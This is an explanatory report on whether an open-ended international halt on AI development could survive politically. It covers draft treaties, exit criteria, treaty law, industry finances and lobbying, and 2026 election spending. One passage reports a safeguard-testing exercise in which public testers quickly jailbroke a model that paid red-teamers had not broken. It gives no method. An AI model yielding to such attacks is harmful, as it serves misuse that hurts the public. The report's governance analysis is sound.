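# Whether an Open-Ended Global Halt on AI Development Could Last Politically

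## What an open-ended global AI halt is, and how it could erode

A global halt on AI development is an agreement among states to stop the development of general AI systems more capable than those that already exist. People go on using the existing systems unless the agreement provides otherwise. Supporters of a halt mostly want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they doubt that anyone could yet control it. A halt is open-ended when it has neither an end date nor exit criteria, which are conditions, agreed in advance, under which the parties loosen or end it. (Some exit criteria do less than end a halt: a relaxation condition raises a limit by one step and leaves the rest of the agreement in force.)

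No global halt on AI development exists as of December 2026, so the evidence on whether one could last politically is indirect. It comes from draft agreements, formal models, AI companies' own pauses and the record of bans on other technologies.

*AI breakout time*, an essay published ahead of the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026, describes two ways to stop AI development. Regulators could freeze each company at its present level, or they could let the laggards catch up with the leader and stop there. Freezing every company now would preserve the current ranking, which every government behind the leader has reason to resent. Letting the laggards catch up would allow a good deal of AI development to continue during the halt.

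### How the proposals would end

An open letter of March 2023, signed by more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts, called on AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 "for at least 6 months". If the labs did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, for which they specified no length. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio support, sets no end date. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". (A Senate bill on data centres, *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reproduces both passages.) The Statement is open-ended in the sense used here because it sets these conditions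 without naming a body to certify the consensus or specifying what share of the public would count as buy-in.

The most detailed text on the subject, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes an open-ended halt. It would postpone superintelligence until the world has adequate safeguards, a wait of "potentially decades". It mentions conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions but leaves the details open to debate.

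Other proposals specify how long a halt would last. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, published "Plan A". Its *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments intervene. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how long such deals stay safe, gives the plan's main dates. The two countries make their deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Development therefore continues under joint regulation for the first six years of the eleven-year agreement and halts for the last five.

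In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a longer stop, which they would build into AI chips. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and one of the group, told Nautilus it would be "temporary but durable" and last "maybe 10 years". He also called the proposal a template that others can specialize in different ways, so that length may not be fixed.

The bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and temporarily pause other advanced AI development, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text, so the details here come from their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence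 Act*. It says the pause would end once a new federal agency is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models, which could happen before anyone has learned how to make the systems safe. The summary's definition of superintelligence is also wide, covering any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A developer who resumes work after the pause might therefore soon run into the permanent ban.

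A permanent ban is open-ended because it has no end date or exit criteria, though its supporters know from the start not to wait for an end. The bill binds only the United States and directs the government to seek agreements abroad.

Sanders introduced the earlier data-centre bill with Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026. It would freeze construction until Congress passes AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Under that wording, the ban would continue if Congress deadlocked, whereas supporters of a pause with an expiry date would have to win again each time it ran out.

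### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, published a model treaty through its Technical Governance Team in November 2025. The treaty has fifteen articles and is the closest thing to a worked example of an open-ended halt.

The United States and China lead a coalition that other states join. The limits are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. No party may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP or permit one in its jurisdiction. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty adds a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training of an existing model.

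These limits are below the compute used to train systems in everyday use. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25. Under the treaty, anyone could keep running DeepSeek-R1, but training it again would be illegal. To check that owners of computing clusters only run such models and don't train them, the treaty requires them to move any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip; sixteen cost roughly $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities.

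A cap on compute alone would not stop capabilities from improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year as algorithms improve. If that continued for five years, a training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would achieve what took about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. The treaty therefore also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, on more efficient AI chips, and on training spread across many sites, which would be hard to monitor. Work on narrow systems, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, stays legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here partly because few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the relevant skills.

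An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, governs by unanimous consent. A technical body under the council tracks chips, monitors training and updates the thresholds. If a state or group tries to build superintelligence anyway, the parties may use sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action.

Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Since then, governments have moved more towards talking about AI risk than towards stopping anything. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) recounts that during the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The same month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious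 AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that American officials also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing models before release.

At their November meeting in Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy and that American labs had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards but, when asked what those were, said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The argument in Washington is over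 whether to slow AI development or stop it. On 30 November Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, outlined legislation to slow development but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and Casar responded by renewing his call for a ban, Common Dreams reports.

### Five ways a halt can fail

Even if governments change their minds and sign a halt agreement, the halt could erode, or weaken over time, in five ways. It helps to distinguish them because a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

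Repeal is the lawful abolition of the rules by the people who made them. Under the MIRI draft, fundamental changes need only the consensus of the Executive Council. While the council has two members, the United States and China could therefore agree to dissolve most of the halt, even if the other signatories objected. A legislature could also repeal its country's laws implementing the agreement, or a purely national ban. In the United States, a later Congress could repeal even a ban that the statute calls permanent.

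Withdrawal is one party's lawful exit while the others remain, and the MIRI draft permits it on a year's notice. Most signatories' exits would be a nuisance, but if the United States or China left, the halt would probably end, since each accepts restraint largely because the other does. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Under a US–China pact not enforced elsewhere, the rest of the world might catch up in a couple of years.

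If exemptions keep widening, the agreement stays in force but restricts less and less. The technical body in the MIRI draft can authorise specialised training runs, such as medical ones, and can revise most definitions unless the Executive Council vetoes the change. Some flexibility seems unavoidable, because a threshold that suits one year's algorithms will not suit the next year's. But each request for an exemption will come with a decent argument, and a system that reads the whole medical literature and reasons about it may be hard to tell from a general one.

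Rules can also stay as written while nobody enforces them. Inspectorates lose funding, governments ignore inquiries, and a confirmed violation may go unpunished because a penalty would upset a trade negotiation. The draft is vulnerable to this because its Executive Council must approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site, and it acts by unanimity. Going by MIRI's summary, either great power could block an inspection of its own facilities, though each would also keep watching the other through its own intelligence services.

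The last route is secret violation. A defection is any resumption of forbidden development by a party, open or secret. It becomes a breakout if the party gains a decisive lead before the others respond. The response window is the time the others have to detect and answer a defection before it becomes a breakout. William Fithian, a statistician who worked on the ten-year proposal, thinks the scale of frontier training makes it difficult to hide. He told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, is more pessimistic about later years, because untracked chips are spreading through smuggling and ordinary sales and developers keep getting better at training across small, scattered clusters. Both could be right, since Fithian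 is describing today's frontier and the paper's concern applies to a halt in its second decade.

Suspicion of a secret violation could damage a halt even if no violation has occurred. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of nullifying the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A strong enough suspicion could lead a government to withdraw.

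### How yearly risk adds up

If a halt faces the same chance *p* of collapse every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A small yearly risk therefore adds up to a large total risk over the periods MIRI has in mind.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 20 years | Chance of lasting 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
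| 2% | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 1% |

For a halt to have a 90 percent chance of reaching year 20, the yearly risk of collapse must be no more than about 0.5 percent. That is hard to achieve with five routes to failure. If each had a 1 percent chance of ending the halt in a given year, independently of the others, the combined yearly risk would be 4.9 percent, close to the row in the table where the halt is more likely than not to have ended by year 20. These rates are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real one. The formula also treats collapse as happening on a specific date, which suits repeal and withdrawal but not exemptions and lax enforcement, since these can leave a halt in force for years after it has stopped preventing much development.

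The larger simplification is assuming a constant yearly risk of collapse. Erosion means that this risk rises. A halt that starts with a 1 percent risk in its first year and adds one percentage point every year after has a 57 percent chance of lasting ten years, about the same as under a constant 5 percent risk, but only a 10 percent chance of lasting twenty. A halt could also become more settled with age. If its risk starts at 5 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year, it has about a 60 percent chance of never collapsing. Its chance of lasting twenty years is 64 percent, about six times that of the first halt, even though its first-year risk is five times as high.

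## Exit criteria, and what a halt risks without them

The lack of exit criteria is one reason to expect a halt to become more likely to collapse the longer it lasts. People bear the burdens of a halt every day, but without agreed criteria, nobody can show that its end is getting closer. With no conditions to work towards, people who want relief will attack the halt itself.

The first premise is truer of some people than of others. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets and forgo useful AI capabilities, though they don't estimate how much. A chipmaker that lost its largest customers would feel the effect at once, as would a researcher whose speciality had become illegal. Most people would keep the AI systems they already use and lose only things they had never had, such as a drug that a better system might have found. Such losses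 are hard to notice, so the daily pressure would probably come from a fairly small number of companies, investors and researchers.

The second premise is mostly right. Researchers could still publish their results, and the MIRI draft provides for a review conference every three years at which the parties could discuss them. But without an agreed standard, a government that wants the halt to continue can call every result insufficient. Publishing criteria also carries a risk. If a halt had five conditions and researchers had met none of them after ten years, its opponents would have a better argument for abandoning it than if no conditions had been published.

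The third premise is a prediction about lobbying. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper on how such agreements should end, predicts that companies with a stake in AI will put substantial effort into meeting any condition for relaxing the limits, whatever its purpose. If there is no condition to meet, they can spend the same money on campaigns for repeal or exemptions. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

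The closest evidence comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The nuclear powers in the treaty accepted disarmament as a goal but did not agree to a timetable. When the members met in 1995 to decide how long to extend the treaty, critics complained that it had achieved too little disarmament, according to Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*. Some wanted to extend it only for limited periods or on conditions, to hold the nuclear powers to their promise. The lack of visible progress therefore led to pressure to limit the treaty's duration, as the argument predicts, but the members made the treaty permanent.

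### Seven kinds of condition

In a July 2026 paper, Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, imagines that China and the members of NATO have signed a limit on training compute like MIRI's, while some states outside the agreement are behind but could catch up. The signatories cannot switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. They would raise the limit in steps, as each relaxation condition is met.

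Finke surveyed eight treaties and treaty regimes, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None specifies criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Most of their exit provisions concern a state that wants to leave before the parties have achieved their goal. Some of the treaties have end dates, such as the START nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow, but those dates don't depend on progress toward the goal.

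Treaties can last without exit criteria. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, and no party has withdrawn. But its parties intend the ban to be permanent, so nobody is waiting for it to end. Its record is weak evidence about how patient people would be with a ban that its supporters describe as temporary.

Finke wants a relaxation condition to have four properties. Accuracy means the parties can meet the condition only once they have dealt with the risks, even though companies will look for easy ways to meet it and other groups may try to stop anyone from meeting it. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the parties have met it. Preserving sovereignty means leaving governments a plausible way out if they change their minds, since a government that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. Precedent means a similar condition has worked in an earlier treaty.

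Accuracy and verifiability tend to conflict. Governments can easily check a date, but they can't easily check whether society is ready for more capable AI. Finke's grades for seven kinds of condition, which include having none at all, reflect this:

| Condition | Accuracy | Preserves sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
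| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Leaving the conditions for later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

(In the body of the paper, Finke calls the precedent for having no condition low rather than medium.)

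Progress in preparedness, which covers AI safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy. It is also the hardest to define. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. The parties could instead list unsolved research problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and relax the limits when researchers solve them. They could also require a system that resists determined attempts to make it produce harmful answers.

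A test of that last kind can easily make a condition seem met when it isn't. In an experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none of them obtained harmful answers to all ten test questions. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded within five days. If the first test had been an exit criterion, the parties would have relaxed the limits because of its result. Regulators could reduce this danger by changing the tests, but every change would make the halt look more open-ended to the people waiting for it to end.

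The best condition depends on what governments care about. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s but expect large economic gains from it, so they have more reason to want to know when they can safely resume. He doesn't add up the grades, but a crude sum shows how much the ranking matters. Suppose a high grade earns 3 points, a medium grade 2 and a low grade 1, and the four properties have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order. Progress in preparedness then scores highest with 23 points, while having no condition and having a fixed time limit tie on 19. With equal weights, the fixed time limit scores highest. Governments that are less worried about judging the risk correctly may therefore settle for a fixed time limit.

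### Finke's five-year deadline

Finke recommends restricting development first and settling the conditions for relaxing the restrictions later, since nobody can yet say what adequate preparedness would be. The parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. The parties would then have five years to agree on the conditions. If they failed, they could agree to extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

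Finke adapts this plan from the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. In 1985 its parties committed mainly to research, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. He puts the limits first because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

A party could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it, whereas the MIRI draft requires twelve. Finke arrived at four months by imagining an outside state that has acquired enough chips to match the signatories and is starting to build a data centre to house them. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so a longer notice period might let the outside state overtake a signatory that was still waiting to leave. If no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up, he would drop the withdrawal clause.

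The plan is vulnerable to deadlock. Setting the conditions and extending the agreement both require the parties' consent, so a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire. Under the MIRI draft, the same deadlock would keep the halt in force. Choosing between the two plans therefore means choosing which side should benefit from a deadlock. Finke suggests that the parties could let a smaller group of signatories approve the conditions, but that group would presumably include the United States and China, whose disagreement is the most likely cause of a deadlock.

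Finke also raises two objections to fixed time limits that apply to his own deadline. AI developers who are confident that the parties won't renew the agreement can spend the remaining time preparing to expand as soon as it ends. An expiry date also tells everyone who wants to influence governments when to focus their efforts. An industry might manage a campaign for the six months before a vote even if it couldn't keep one up for twenty years.

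### Who would certify that a halt can end?

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions they propose, and possible additions such as solving AI-caused unemployment. The hardest question to settle is who would decide that the world had met each condition.

One proposed condition for ending the halt is a strong field of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, with several years of success in solving problems. The treaty's technical body could assess this record, since it would already be testing permitted models to see whether the compute limits needed revising. But the record would cover only existing models and new ones trained within the limit. Scher and colleagues expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only in much more capable systems, when humanity could no longer recover from a failure. Years of success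 with weaker systems would therefore not show whether alignment methods would work on stronger ones, and the halt would prevent anyone from collecting better evidence. If nobody could ever prove that the stronger systems were safe, the condition would never be met and the halt would continue by default.

Another condition is a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Governments could ask a council of experts to certify this consensus, as Finke proposes, but they would have to agree on its members. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. These researchers know the systems best, but many would lose their jobs in a halt and so would have a personal interest in declaring it over. A council without them would lack expertise, and the companies could accuse governments of packing it. Even an impartial council might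 give more weight to the risk of extinction than a government mainly worried about unemployment would.

Strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI would be easier to certify. Inspectors could check whether chips had gone missing, and governments could count incidents. Finke reports that the AI Risk Repository, a public database, recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. He points out that a group that wanted to prolong the halt could cause incidents on purpose. A low incident count over a few years with today's systems would also be weak evidence about more capable ones.

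The remaining condition is a globally monitored AI project that proceeds "with due caution". Anyone could see whether the project existed, but the parties would have to agree on what counted as due caution. The project would itself develop more capable AI, so they would also need rules for when it should stop and start. Finke also notes that if the condition required a particular state to take part, that state could prolong the halt by staying out.

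Whatever these bodies concluded, the United States and China would make the final decision through the Executive Council. A company would therefore struggle to get the whole halt ended early, because it would have to win over both governments. But it could instead persuade one of them to withdraw, and no certificate from an expert council would prevent that.

### Leaving a treaty with no exit clause

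If the treaty didn't say how the halt could end, general treaty law would apply. Most of that law is in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which is separate from the ozone convention. Finke quotes the three articles most relevant here.

Under Article 54, states can end a treaty or withdraw from it as its own terms provide, or at any time if all the parties consent. Universal consent is hard to get for an agreement that aims to include almost every country, since one holdout could block a lawful end. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by letting the Executive Council amend the treaty for all parties.

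Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a treaty has no provision for ending or leaving it, a party may not withdraw unless the parties evidently intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A treaty without a withdrawal clause therefore binds states more tightly than one with an ordinary clause, at least legally.

Article 62 allows a party to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Finke thinks that an outside state with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories might qualify. But this probably wouldn't count as unforeseen, because Scher and colleagues already list countries outside the agreement among the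 main threats to it. The more carefully the drafters anticipated such dangers, the less a party that wanted to leave could rely on Article 62.

A legal barrier to leaving can also backfire. Helfer explains in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that states will leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient if leaving is too easy, but if it is too hard, they may refuse to sign or may break the rules when costs rise unexpectedly. The MIRI draft makes leaving very hard. During the one-year notice period, a departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment, and the remaining parties may still use force if it later tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues defend these barriers by arguing that one country's departure could set off a race. But a great power that had decided to race would be unlikely to disable its own chips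 first. It would have more reason to cheat or to leave without observing the terms.

### What other treaties suggest about duration

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, has studied how long states intend their agreements to last, using a random sample of 234 from the United Nations Treaty Series. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) reports that the typical agreement has a finite duration, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic ones. An earlier study of hers, which Onderco cites, found that about half of security treaties have a finite duration, with an average term of five years.

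*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) argues that, contrary to a common assumption, permanent promises aren't necessarily more serious. When governments can't predict who will gain from an agreement, a limited term can make their promises more credible, because each government can risk complying until the next negotiation.

Her main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to stabilise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. The parties settled the dispute by limiting the agreement's term. They changed the quotas in later agreements in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and by the last of these Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Cooperation continued even though no single agreement lasted very long. In her book's opening chapter, *(Re)discovering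 the continent*, Koremenos goes further and argues that when uncertainty is high enough, states won't make an agreement unless its duration is finite.

Uncertainty about AI is very high, so her theory implies that governments would resist an open-ended halt before it began. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the NPT to last indefinitely, but Onderco describes how American allies in Europe objected, partly because they feared falling behind in nuclear technology. Italy's representative compared a permanent treaty to "an iron corset" that might burst if later generations couldn't adjust it. Germany wanted a term of five to ten years, and the negotiators settled on 25.

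The NPT also limited what could happen when its first 25 years were up. Its members had to choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods, so they could not end it by majority vote. By 1995 the European allies no longer objected to a permanent treaty. The United States had given them military support, and several of them had come to see nuclear weapons as less desirable. An AI halt could copy this arrangement, or it could have no end date but allow the parties to call for a review after a set time, as the ban on Antarctic mining does. Either would give impatient governments a chance to press for changes without a failed vote ending the halt.

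Ordinary fixed terms would be riskier for an AI halt than they were for coffee agreements. When a coffee agreement lapsed, prices might swing until the parties signed another, but if a halt lapsed for a year, someone might train a system that no later agreement could undo. Each renewal could also fail. A halt with five-year terms would need three renewals to reach its twentieth year. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the halt would have a 73 percent chance of getting through all three, even if nothing else went wrong. That is equivalent to an added risk of about 1.6 percent a year. Five-year terms would therefore make a halt more durable only if they reduced other risks, such as withdrawal and cheating, by at least that much.

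Supporters of an open-ended halt can point to treaties of unlimited duration that have survived for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention is one, although Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation. Members extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

The record is worse for treaties of unlimited duration between two rival powers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2002. In 2019 it also left their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, citing Russian violations. Each treaty lasted about three decades, within the range MIRI thinks a halt might need, but neither could continue once one of its two main parties left. A halt led by the United States and China would have many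 more members, but it would depend on two governments in much the same way.

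## Commercial pressure and lobbying

If the United States and China led a halt, companies that make their money by building better AI would pressure both governments. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake can defeat a much larger one. Each member of a large group gets only a tiny share of what the group wins, and gets it whether or not they helped, so most people leave the work to others. In a small group, one member's share may be large enough to justify paying for the whole campaign.

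A halt fits this pattern well. If it prevented a catastrophe, everyone would benefit, including people who had done nothing to bring the halt about. Its costs would fall mainly on AI developers, chipmakers, cloud providers and their investors, who already employ lobbyists. Investors would also benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, but no more than anyone else, and each would bear the full loss on their own shares. Quartz reports that Amodei himself, in a January 2026 essay, called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap".

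Lobbying is cheap compared with the money at stake. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. If a halt would halve the value of a company that size, a campaign that cut the chance of a halt by one percentage point would be worth $8.75 billion to the shareholders. The two main AI political networks together spent about $117 million on the 2026 midterm elections.

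### What a halt would cost the industry

Anthropic's finances are a useful guide because the company had to publish them before selling shares. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's reading of the company's prospectus.

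Anthropic has promised to spend far more than this on computing. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate of about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of it under contracts the company cannot cancel. It owes Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion regardless of how much of their capacity it uses. A later estimate in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* puts its total commitments at about $900 billion.

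The suppliers also own part of Anthropic. Alongside the public offering, seven chip and cloud companies agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). A halt would reduce the value of those shares and the demand for what these companies sell. Mint cites estimates that Anthropic's seven founders also hold shares, worth about $20 billion each, and that around 2,800 employees could hold at least $1 million each.

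Ordinary savers would also lose money. AI stocks accounted for nearly three quarters of the gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in roughly the first ten months of 2026, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). The losses would be spread more widely than Olson's theory assumes, but that would probably make a halt harder to keep, because the companies could claim to be defending people's pensions.

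A halt on training would leave much of the business intact. Under the MIRI draft agreement, Anthropic could stop paying for large new training runs and keep selling its existing models, which would bring in about $67 billion a year at the third-quarter pace. Customers abandon old models because better ones appear, and none would appear during an effective halt. Sales would therefore not necessarily collapse once models stopped improving, even though more than 80 percent of one recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

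Competition from cheaper models would be a more serious threat to that revenue. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that open models, which anyone can download, are only about four months behind closed ones, according to Yeni Şafak. If a halt let trailing developers catch up, customers could get a model as good as Anthropic's Claude for little more than the cost of running it, but if it froze every developer at its present level, Anthropic could keep charging for its lead. The MIRI draft is closer to a freeze, because matching today's best models would probably take more training compute than the treaty allows.

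A halt would cost shareholders the growth they had paid for. After its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If investors would pay only five times revenue for a company that could no longer improve its product, its value would fall by 81 percent, to about $336 billion. The multiple of five is only an illustration, and sales of existing models could keep growing for years as more businesses adopted them.

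Most of that loss would come as soon as investors believed the halt was real, but the incentive to lobby would remain. In this example, anyone who bought shares after the crash would make about five times their money if the halt ended and the old price returned. The industry's strength might fade, however, since its revenue would grow more slowly and its researchers would find other work.

### How companies could weaken a halt without repealing it

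A federal bill in the United States must pass both houses of Congress and survive a possible presidential veto. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out that a determined opponent can therefore stop or dilute a bill much more easily than supporters can pass it. This would help the companies before a halt became law, but afterwards it would make the halt harder to repeal. The companies would then do better to lobby for changes to details that officials can alter without a new law.

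One such detail is the compute threshold. Suppose companies persuaded the technical body in the MIRI draft to raise the limit on training runs from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP by arguing that the old limit was holding up medical research. Few voters would notice a change of one digit in an exponent. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the change would have the same effect as about two years of algorithmic progress.

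Companies could also press for a narrower definition of what the halt forbids. An opinion article, Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), argues that the industry should release new models more slowly while continuing to develop them and invest in computing. If governments interpreted a halt this way, companies could keep building more capable systems for internal use. Supporters of a halt would gain little, because a system its developers could not control might do harm before its release.

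Anthropic's lobbyists have already promoted a bill that defines the government's powers narrowly. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy group, objected to an October 2026 draft that would let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. A halt could not meet that test, because nobody can show that a model that doesn't exist yet is about to cause a disaster. After the draft leaked, one of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise it, particularly on whether federal rules would override state laws, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

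A national-security exemption would have supporters inside government. OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, gives national security as one reason to keep building smarter AI. A defence ministry might ask for a single training run to find weaknesses in its own networks. The contractor would then keep its researchers, chips and skill at training large models, much as Japanese whalers kept their fleet under an exemption for research. The other great power would struggle to tell the exempt run from a violation, so the exemption could end the halt even if the model was harmless.

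Cutting the inspection budget would attract less attention than repealing the halt. Suppose inspectors visit each large computing site at random, four times a year on average, and a forbidden training run takes five months. The run has about a 19 percent chance of finishing without a visit. If a smaller budget halves the number of visits, the chance rises to 43 percent, with no change in the rules. Congress also has to renew most agencies' funding every year, so opponents could cut off the inspectorate's funding just by blocking a spending bill. To repeal the halt, they would have to pass new legislation.

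### Money in the 2026 elections

The industry's largest political network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its donors include Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The network wants light federal regulation in place of state laws. It funds Democrats and Republicans through separate committees, and its nonprofit arm can pay for advertisements without naming donors, as HR NEWS explains in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Meta set up its own committee, partly to oppose state regulation, as Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025).

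Public First, the main network on the other side, supports stricter regulation. One of its groups had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, according to NDTV Profit. The victory also caused problems for the winners, as OpenAI's employees protested and Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation.

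Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These win rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. It lost most of its competitive races, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator who lost, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (2026).

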